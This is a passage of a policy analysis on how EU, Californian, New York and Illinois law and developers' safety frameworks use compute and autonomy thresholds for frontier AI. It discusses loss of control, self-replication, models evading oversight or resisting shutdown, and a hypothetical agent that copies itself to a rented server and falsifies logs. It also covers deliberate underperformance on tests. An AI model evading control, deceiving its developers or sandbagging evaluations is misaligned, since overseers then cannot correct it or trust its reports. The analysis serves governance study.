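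One new reason could be that other models had improved. If the leading models could by then complete month-long tasks, a model limited to day-long tasks would no longer match them, even though it was as autonomous as before. A compute threshold that rises with the largest training run has the same weakness. The company might also remove the browser and command line from its service and argue that the model no longer had access to those tools. That argument would be much weaker if anyone could download the model and reconnect it to them.

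### ESM3 as a test of designation

The closest real test of this route concerns biology rather than autonomy. ESM3, a family of models from the company EvolutionaryScale, predicts and designs proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues argue that ESM3 should have the extra duties because it could help someone develop a biological weapon, but they conclude that the Act does not currently regulate it in a meaningful way.

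They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They describe these judgements as subjective and have not validated them by experiment. They also point out that Annex XIII gives biological sequences as an example of a relevant input or output, and that ESM3 is among the most advanced models for protein design. If ESM3 were a general-purpose model, Article 51 would therefore let the Commission designate it despite its low training compute.

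Article 51 covers only general-purpose models, which is the obstacle to designating ESM3. The Commission's guidelines tie general-purpose status to language, and ESM3 produces proteins. The guidelines also list models built only to model weather patterns or physical systems as examples outside the law's scope. Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the Commission read "generality" more broadly and designate ESM3, preferably while also revising the guidelines. Amending Article 51 so that a model could be classified as posing systemic risk without being general-purpose would be a slower remedy.

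They give 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest version of ESM3, which has 1.4 billion parameters and is free to download, but that figure almost certainly belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion. With the 771 billion training tokens they report, the usual estimate for the smallest version is about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. This correction makes their case harder, because the downloadable version would then miss the 10^23 criterion as well as the language criterion, and could qualify only through the guidelines' exception for models that are general in fact.

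An autonomous language agent would meet the requirement that ESM3 fails, since it generates text. But the example also shows that a mention in Annex XIII achieves little by itself. The Commission still has not designated a biological model on the basis of biological sequences, even though they are a much more definite criterion than autonomy.

### The Joint Research Centre's proposals

The Commission has commissioned research on replacing or supplementing the compute threshold. In October 2025 its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, published six external studies on subjects including compute, capabilities and user numbers. The European Commission (2025) expects the studies to inform its work under the Act, but they do not represent its official position.

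The most relevant paper is *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) by Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren. It proposes running a model on several benchmarks and combining the results into one weighted score. The weights come from principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the main patterns by which scores rise and fall together across models. The regulator would set the cut-off by choosing a reference model. This would supply three things that Annex XIII lacks (a scale, weights and a cut-off), along with a repeatable set of tests.

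The benchmarks Hobbhahn and colleagues give as examples do not measure autonomy. MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond are multiple-choice tests, MATH level 5 contains difficult competition mathematics problems, and HumanEval contains short programming exercises. None requires a model to keep working for hours, recover from its mistakes or obtain resources. The regulator could add agent tests, but the weighting method may limit their effect, because a score based on what the benchmarks have in common will tend to understate the autonomy of a model that is average at exams but exceptional at working alone.

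Hobbhahn and colleagues also propose having an expert group oversee the choice of benchmarks, updating the benchmarks every six months, and taking measures to stop companies from deliberately underperforming on them. Frequent updates would help because leading models soon reach the top of any fixed benchmark, which then can't distinguish between them. Frequent updates would also make it harder for a company starting a long training run to know which test its model will face.

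A companion study, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (2025) by Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, addresses the earlier question of which models are general-purpose. It measures abilities such as comprehension, abstraction and logical reasoning, and again has no separate measure of autonomy. Another study in the series, described in CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, proposes the number of people using a model as an indicator of systemic risk. The series therefore gives the Commission detailed proposals for measuring general capability and reach, but none for scoring autonomy.

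### Duties after classification

The provider of a systemic-risk model has the same duties whether the model qualifies through compute or designation. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering.

Autonomy becomes much more prominent at this stage. Just before enforcement began, the Commission listed loss of human control among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show compliance, covers this risk in more detail. Its safety and security chapter names loss of control as one of four risks that every signatory must assess, along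 with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists self-replication as a possible cause. Signatories should consider capabilities such as autonomous operation, long-term planning and evading human oversight when they identify risks. They must also define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Each developer chooses its own tiers, so two companies could set different limits for self-replication.

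The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explains that providers that follow the Code send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. Companies that have not signed the Code must describe how they will comply by other means. The Act therefore selects models above 10^25 FLOP by their training compute, and their developers test them for dangerous autonomy afterwards. The developer of the hypothetical model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would have no duty under the Act to run these tests unless the Commission designated the model, even if it was better at copying itself than models above the threshold.

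### Enforcement up to December 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to the EU market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

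The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. According to Mätzler, providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) that the Commission had not publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents before.

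These steps concern enforcement of existing duties and do not extend those duties to more autonomous models below the threshold. The Commission does not appear to have publicly designated any model under Annex XIII, whether for autonomy or on other grounds. It also does not appear to have adopted a delegated act changing the 10^25 threshold or adding benchmarks, or to have published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a July 2026 law that amended other parts of the Act, did not change Article 52.

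Designating models for their autonomy would also take scarce expertise. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, as Stan reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). It has no agreed test from the EU's standards bodies to use. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet asked those bodies to write any standards for general-purpose models.

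## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a frontier AI law that applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The European Commission can bring a smaller model under the EU's rules because of its capabilities, but no official can do so under these state laws. Their definitions of catastrophic risk and reportable incidents do refer to autonomy, and large developers must follow capability thresholds that they set for themselves. The original version of SB 1047, an earlier California bill, would have covered some models based on their expected performance, which was the closest US lawmakers came to a performance trigger before 2025.

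### SB 1047's performance clause

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. A law firm's alert on JD Supra described the bill as focusing on state-of-the-art models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the 20 March version also included models that could reasonably be expected to perform similarly on commonly used benchmarks.

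The 16 April text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) made the comparison more specific. It covered a model if the developer used enough compute that the model could reasonably be expected to match or beat one trained in 2024 with more than 10^26 operations. Performance was to be measured on benchmarks commonly used to assess the general performance of leading models.

This clause would have accounted for improvements in algorithms. If the compute needed for a given level of performance fell threefold a year, a model trained in 2026 with about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would match the 2024 reference model, and the bill would have covered it. Because the clause concerned expected performance, a developer could in principle apply it before training began, when the bill's first duties took effect. But it relied on general benchmarks, which can understate a model's autonomy.

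The clause was also vague, because it didn't name the benchmarks or explain how close a "similar" score had to be. The reference model did not exist. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (June 2024) estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of 10^26 operations. Before training its own model, a developer would have had to compare it with a hypothetical one.

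People who followed the bill closely described its scope differently. The commentary *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* said developers did not have to do anything if their model was below 10^26 FLOP and not projected to reach the 2024 state of the art. The campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* described the covered models as substantially more powerful than any in existence. On the committee's estimate, those two standards were about a factor of ten apart in compute. The commentary also called for a clearer definition of the "hazardous capabilities" the bill was meant to prevent.

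The 5 June 2024 version of the California bill deleted the performance clause. To be covered, a model now had to exceed 10^26 operations and use computing power worth more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The amended text doesn't explain the change, but the motive may have been to reassure small companies. The Assembly committee defended the bill by stressing that only models above $100 million would be affected and that start-ups would not face exorbitant costs. A small company could easily tell that it was below a cost limit, whereas the performance clause would have covered cheaper models every year as algorithms improved.

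The amendment reversed how the bill's coverage would change over time, because cheaper computing would now take models out of the bill. At the optimistic price that Heim and Koessler used, 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, so a developer would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to reach $100 million.

The Assembly committee recognised that a fixed compute figure might become outdated, since models trained with 10^25 operations might become dangerous and those trained with 10^26 might prove harmless. Its amendments therefore let a state agency change the compute figure from 2027, but not the cost figure. The bill passed with this arrangement, according to Inside Global Tech. The agency's power would have been of little use against small but capable models, because a model that cost $7 million to train would have been exempt even if the agency had lowered the compute threshold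 to 10^25.

### Capability as a way out of SB 1047

Until June 2024, SB 1047 also exempted some models from duties based on their capabilities. The April text let a developer claim a "limited duty exemption" for a covered model if the developer could reasonably rule out that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. Hazardous capabilities included causing at least $500 million of damage by autonomously doing things that would be crimes if a human did them.

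A developer could claim the exemption before training if the planned model would score lower on all relevant benchmarks than a model that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities, and would be no more capable in general. Otherwise, the developer had to take precautions, such as maintaining the ability to shut the model down, until testing showed that the model qualified. The assessment had to allow for later fine-tuning, access to tools and combination with other software. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts modified the model to bring it out. The developer then had to certify its conclusion under penalty of perjury.

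This design used training compute to determine which models were covered and capability to determine whether the main duties applied. But developers judged the capability of their own models and had an interest in finding them harmless. The Assembly committee's amendments removed the exemption. Every developer of a covered model would instead have to assess, before using or releasing the model, whether it was reasonably capable of causing critical harm.

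Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

### The expert report's advice on thresholds

Newsom also asked for the expert report that Bommasani and colleagues completed in June 2025. They describe thresholds as "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advise lawmakers to decide first what a policy should achieve. Different duties could then have different thresholds. For example, training compute might be good enough for deciding who must publish basic information, while the number of users might better indicate whose incidents matter most.

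Bommasani and colleagues also recommend a way to adapt thresholds over time, including by replacing the metric. A state following this advice could start with a compute threshold and switch to a capability measure once a reliable one exists. California's next law kept the compute threshold and added a yearly review.

### What the three laws require

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a stricter version of it. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the original combined 10^26 operations with a $100 million cost test, but the final version adopted California's definition. Illinois followed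 on 6 July 2026 with a law that, according to Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), builds on the other two to create a state-led national standard.

The table draws on the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the amended RAISE Act in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

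| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Annual revenue for the full set of duties | More than $500 million, including affiliates | Same | Same |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe it occurred | Same as New York |
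| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Main maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |

The compute count includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes that a developer makes to an earlier model. If a company trained a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then used 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and the laws would apply. The definition doesn't mention compute used to generate synthetic training data, and it leaves out inference.

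Every developer above the compute threshold must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. The developer must also report critical safety incidents and must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

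Developers that also pass the revenue test count as "large" and have additional duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments for each new model, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. New York and Illinois will also require large developers to file a statement identifying their owners and to share the cost of administering the law.

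The revenue test could exempt the developer of a very autonomous model from the requirement to have a safety framework. For example, a well-funded start-up could train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations before it had significant sales. It would still have to report incidents, but if it failed to, it would not face the main penalties in any of the three laws, because those apply only to large developers.

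These laws do not cover a model trained with less compute than their threshold, whatever its developer earns. The hypothetical model that could do half of a set of day-long software tasks was trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of that threshold. In SB 53's findings, California's legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier or from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

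### Where autonomy enters

The California and New York laws define an "artificial intelligence model" partly as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy". This describes AI models in general and sets no minimum level. Autonomy has more effect in the definition of catastrophic risk, which is almost identical in the three laws. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

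- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evade the control of its developer or user

The second item concerns what a model does and how closely anyone supervises it. It probably doesn't apply if a criminal asks a model to write malicious code and then carries out the attack personally. It would apply to an agent that chose targets and broke into them unattended, if the damage was large enough. The laws don't define "meaningful", so it is unclear whether someone who approves hundreds of actions an hour without reading them provides meaningful oversight.

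These definitions determine which risks a developer already above 10^26 operations must manage, but they do not bring any model under the laws. A developer cannot reasonably confine its framework to weapons, because the statutory definition also includes a model committing crimes unsupervised or escaping control.

Autonomy also matters in incident reporting. Loss of control of a frontier model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. No one has to be hurt, but the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it.

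Suppose a company's coding agent rents a server without permission and copies itself onto it, and an engineer finds and deletes the copy the next day. The company would not have to report this as a loss of control, because nobody was injured. If the agent had also falsified its logs to hide the copy from the company, the deception category might apply. The company would make the initial judgement about whether the risk had materially increased.

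SB 1047 would have set a lower threshold for this kind of incident. Its June 2024 version counted any case in which a covered model did something on its own that no user had asked for, if this materially raised the risk that a hazardous capability would be used, even without injury or deception. The narrower definition in the later laws spares companies from reporting every minor malfunction, but regulators may not learn of early signs that a model can act outside its developer's control.

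Developers often run new models on their own research and engineering work before releasing them, sometimes with access to valuable code and computers. A law that applied only when a product went on sale would not cover this period. A large developer's framework must cover the catastrophic risks from this internal use, including a model circumventing oversight. In California, the developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. In New York, any schedule other than every three months needs the state's agreement.

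California's whistleblower protections extend a little further than its other duties. They cover safety staff at a frontier developer who report a specific and substantial danger from any of the company's general-purpose models, including those below the compute threshold. These employees could therefore be protected when they warn the state about a small but highly autonomous model that the company has no duty to report on.

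### Company thresholds with legal force

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it applies safeguards based on the results. A company that violates its own framework can be fined. New York and Illinois have the same rule.

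An autonomy threshold can therefore become legally enforceable even if no legislator chose it. Several companies already have such thresholds in their frameworks. Suppose a company promises in its framework that outside experts will review a model's security before release if the model can copy itself to a new server in at least half of its test attempts. If the company releases such a model without the review, California's attorney general can sue. A competitor that made no such promise would not break this rule by releasing a model with the same test results.

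For these duties, compute determines which models the law covers, and the company's own test is a second trigger. The company chooses the test, runs it and interprets the result. This lets the people with the most technical knowledge set the details, and they can update a test much faster than a legislature can. But it also gives a company several ways to avoid a duty.

The simplest way for a company to limit its duties is to promise less in its framework. A commitment to "consider" further safeguards is much harder to enforce than a commitment to delay a release, so the threat of penalties may discourage precise commitments. New York requires slightly more, since frameworks there must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. A company could also lower a model's measured autonomy by testing it with a weak scaffold or a small inference budget, unless its framework specifies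 how hard testers must try to bring out the model's abilities. Falsely claiming that the model had stayed below the threshold would be a violation, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

The company can also change the threshold, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. On a literal reading, it could raise its autonomy threshold on 1 March, release a model on 2 March that would have exceeded the old threshold, and publish the change and its justification at the end of the month. The public would learn of the change only after the release, and the company might still have complied with its framework throughout.

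Detecting violations is another problem. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. California's law requires companies to describe in their frameworks how they use outside assessors, but it doesn't require an independent check that they kept their promises. Companies may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

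Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, an auditor with no financial interest in the company will have access to unredacted documents and will report each year on whether the company has substantially complied. The company cannot make the auditor's payment depend on the result, and must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

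An auditor could discover that a model had crossed the company's autonomy threshold but the promised security review never took place. But the statute doesn't require the auditor to repeat the capability tests or judge whether the threshold was sensible, so the auditor could report full compliance even if the threshold was far too high.

The penalties may also be too small to change a major release decision. SB 53, California's law, caps fines at $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for a later one. For a model that cost $100 million, the maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million. Bad publicity and the risk of other lawsuits may matter more to a company than SB 53's fines.

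### Reviewing the definitions

California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The legislature would have to amend the law to change them, so the process is slower than the one in SB 1047, which would have let an agency adjust the compute threshold by regulation.

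The department could recommend adding a measure of capability or autonomy. But SB 53 requires it to consider whether developers can find out before training or release whether the law will cover them, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Training compute does well on the first two criteria, while an autonomy test does worse because it is run after training and its result depends on the scaffold. Outsiders with access to the model could repeat an autonomy test, but would usually need company or cloud records to check training compute. The department must also consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, many of which are based on compute.

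New York's new office will use yearly reports from 2028 to recommend any changes to the state's law, and Illinois will do the same for its own law from 2029. New York's office can also make rules to implement the law and may consider additional reporting requirements. It could perhaps ask large developers for more information about autonomy tests, but the law gives it no express power to lower the compute threshold.

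Early assessments support the laws' emphasis on disclosure. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier*, published in October 2026, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report published that November by Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, calls SB 53 a critical first step. The report describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government the means to check their claims.

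Ziosi and colleagues also note that models have now found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases, risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed. They conclude that California needs to strengthen its ability to test models and ensure that companies report enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which could make AI improve very rapidly. That risk could first arise inside a company, where the state depends heavily on the developer's own assessments.

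There is still little official evidence of how well SB 53's incident definitions work. The Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027, and the individual reports are exempt from public records requests. The summary may show how many incidents companies reported, but not how many cases of unauthorised autonomous behaviour they left out because nobody was hurt.

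## Autonomy thresholds in the developers' own safety frameworks

While legislatures were settling on compute thresholds, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote autonomy triggers for their own models into their safety frameworks. The first versions all treated a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help as a reason for stricter precautions. None of the three companies now treats that ability as an automatic trigger. They focus instead on models that could automate AI research.

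### Anthropic's test for self-replication

Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs. A model needed the stricter ASL-3 safeguards, which included better protection against theft, if it showed early signs of being able to replicate autonomously. Anthropic defined these signs as a 50% success rate on a list of tasks, such as writing a worm that used a language model to spread between vulnerable computers.

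A legislator could have copied this trigger almost word for word, because it specified the tasks, a pass mark and a consequence. The timing of tests also depended partly on compute, because Anthropic had to repeat them whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) rose fourfold, and at least every three months.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the threshold with a "checkpoint", the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model further and speed up its work on safeguards, but ASL-3 would no longer apply automatically. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the original threshold as a stopgap while the company developed a better sense of the threats. Anthropic had since concluded that replication at the original level did not require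 ASL-3.

Anthropic also stopped specifying its tests in advance and instead required its staff to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It reasoned that fixed tests might miss new risks or raise false alarms, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

In the same update, Anthropic admitted some lapses under the old policy. It had replaced the autonomy tasks listed in the policy without amending the text. Some tests had also lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and rewrote the policy to remove the ambiguity about changing tasks.

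The 2024 revision may well have corrected a badly calibrated test, but the company that decided the ASL-3 safeguards were unnecessary would also have had to pay for them.

### OpenAI's move to a research category

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked "model autonomy" alongside cyberattacks, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and rated each risk from low to critical. Autonomy was critical if a model could profitably survive and replicate with minimal human instruction, escape from OpenAI's computers despite existing security, or do AI research entirely by itself. OpenAI would not release a model that still rated high after safeguards, and would stop developing one that still rated critical.

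In April 2025 OpenAI split its autonomy category. AI self-improvement kept its own thresholds, while long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became "research categories". OpenAI would study these and develop tests for them, but it no longer had to add safeguards when a model reached a particular level. To be tracked, a risk now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either sudden or irreversible. OpenAI said it made this change because the research categories could cause severe harm but did not yet meet all these criteria.

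Requiring a capability to be measurable is sensible when someone has to enforce the rule. But a dangerous capability can then trigger no duties because nobody has a good test for it, which gives a company little reason to develop a test quickly.

Even for tracked capabilities, OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on safeguards. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds that the group reviews a written report on whether the safeguards work before making its recommendation.

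In November 2026, OpenAI also introduced safety cases in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now requires one review before staff can use a research model and another before public release. These reviews are due when access widens, so they do not depend on a reliable autonomy score.

### Google DeepMind's move from replication to misalignment

Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework listed autonomy as a risk domain alongside biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. A model reached the "critical capability level" for autonomy if it could acquire resources and use them to run and sustain more copies of itself on rented hardware. This was the most direct threshold for self-replication in the three companies' frameworks.

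The February 2025 version dropped that level. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* describes this version as covering misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its aims from its overseers. Google DeepMind said it wanted to address the risk of an autonomous system deliberately undermining human control, so its new levels concerned how well a model understands the setting it runs in (situational awareness) and whether it can get around basic oversight (stealth).

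These abilities do not fully replace the old threshold. A criminal could steal a model and instruct it to rent servers and spread. The model would not need to hide this from its operator, who wants it to replicate, but the original autonomy level would have covered this replication.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) extended its misalignment rules to models that could greatly accelerate AI research, because such a model might also act without direction. News coverage, including Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), emphasised models that might resist being switched off. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the current version, dates from April 2026 and puts misalignment and machine learning research in one section. Stealth and situational awareness now have a "tracked" level, and the only critical levels in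 that section concern research.

An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the tracked levels an improvement but criticises the new governance section as thin. It finds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited external accountability.

### Automating AI research as the new trigger

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in 2024, when it demoted replication, and split the new threshold in two in March 2025. The lower one, AI R&D-4, was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic says it concentrates on this field because faster AI research could make every other dangerous capability arrive sooner. It also expects AI research to suit its models' current strengths and to be easier to assess than other fields.

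The three companies have defined similar thresholds in different units:

| Framework | Acceleration of AI research | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The model helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
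| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI progress becomes substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI progress is, or is expected to become, twice as fast as without AI's help, plausibly because of automation | Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost |

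Several of these thresholds describe the pace of a whole company's research, which no test of a single model can establish. An outside assessor would need confidential records of what the company trained, how much compute it used and what its staff did. The same model might also meet the threshold at a company that used it for most of its research but not at one that rarely used it. A regulator therefore could not apply such a threshold to a model as simply as it can apply a compute threshold.

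### A close call on Claude Opus 4.6

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. It conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to identify the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, because it had promised one for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and this commitment reduced the harm that a wrong judgement about the threshold could do.

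Anthropic's evidence on research automation included a survey of its staff about their use of the model. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument did not account for the possibility that research could speed up greatly before it was fully automated.

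METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone.

Anthropic turned to surveys partly because its tests had become too easy, and a test can rule out a capability only while models still fail it. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that models were scoring close to the maximum on the company's best task-based tests.

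### The February 2026 rewrite

Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 decision, Anthropic replaced its entire *Responsible Scaling Policy* with version 3.0. An earlier version had allowed Anthropic to deploy a model only if the model was far enough from every threshold or the required safeguards were in place. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic planned to do itself from what it recommended for the whole industry, and Anthropic said it could not commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

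Anthropic's reason was that overall risk depends on every developer, and that if one company paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Anthropic kept a commitment to delay development if it had or would soon have a highly capable model and had clear evidence that no competitor was close behind. It also promised to match its competitors' safety measures if it had strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model had adequate measures. To apply either condition, Anthropic would need information about its competitors that it may not have.

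GovAI valued the regular risk reports that the new version requires but noted that they still depend largely on self-reporting. It worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company would not keep. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by one of the people who developed the idea of such policies with METR in 2023, defends the rewrite. According to the essay, one original aim was to force companies to work urgently on safeguards by making training conditional on them. A company is under less pressure to do so if it can miss its plan and continue training.

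### How Anthropic came to declare its threshold met

The rewritten policy has a single threshold for automated research, which a company can reach by either of the two routes in the table. For the acceleration route, Anthropic defines doubled progress as achieving in one year what would otherwise take two. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, so effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Over two normal years it would grow 9 × 9 = 81-fold, so progress has doubled if effective compute grows that much in one year.

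The new pace must be double both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has observed without such help over at least three model generations. Anthropic has to estimate the expected pace because it cannot repeat the same year without AI.

Anthropic clarified this definition in April 2026 and revised it again on 8 July. The July revision addressed a case in which AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down, so overall progress stayed constant. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, which it meant to capture the start of rapid self-improvement. It admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". The revision made the threshold harder to reach, and it took effect one week before 15 July, the date on which the next risk report assessed the company's models.

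That report, published in August, put the acceleration below a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR saw the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In Anthropic's example, this would mean a rise of about 76-fold in a year instead of 81-fold. Given how uncertain the baseline is, that difference is far too small to settle whether the July models had crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from these models was low but considered it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

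On 10 November Anthropic disclosed in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because it covers acceleration that the company either observes or expects. According to a document dated one day earlier, Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though this judgment was somewhat uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerned only that model, while the prospectus concerned the company's direction. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's policy page or in its newsroom.

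A trigger based on a forecast lets a company act before the danger arrives, unlike one based on past results, but it is harder to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but outsiders cannot retrace how it reached them.

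### METR's October 2026 review

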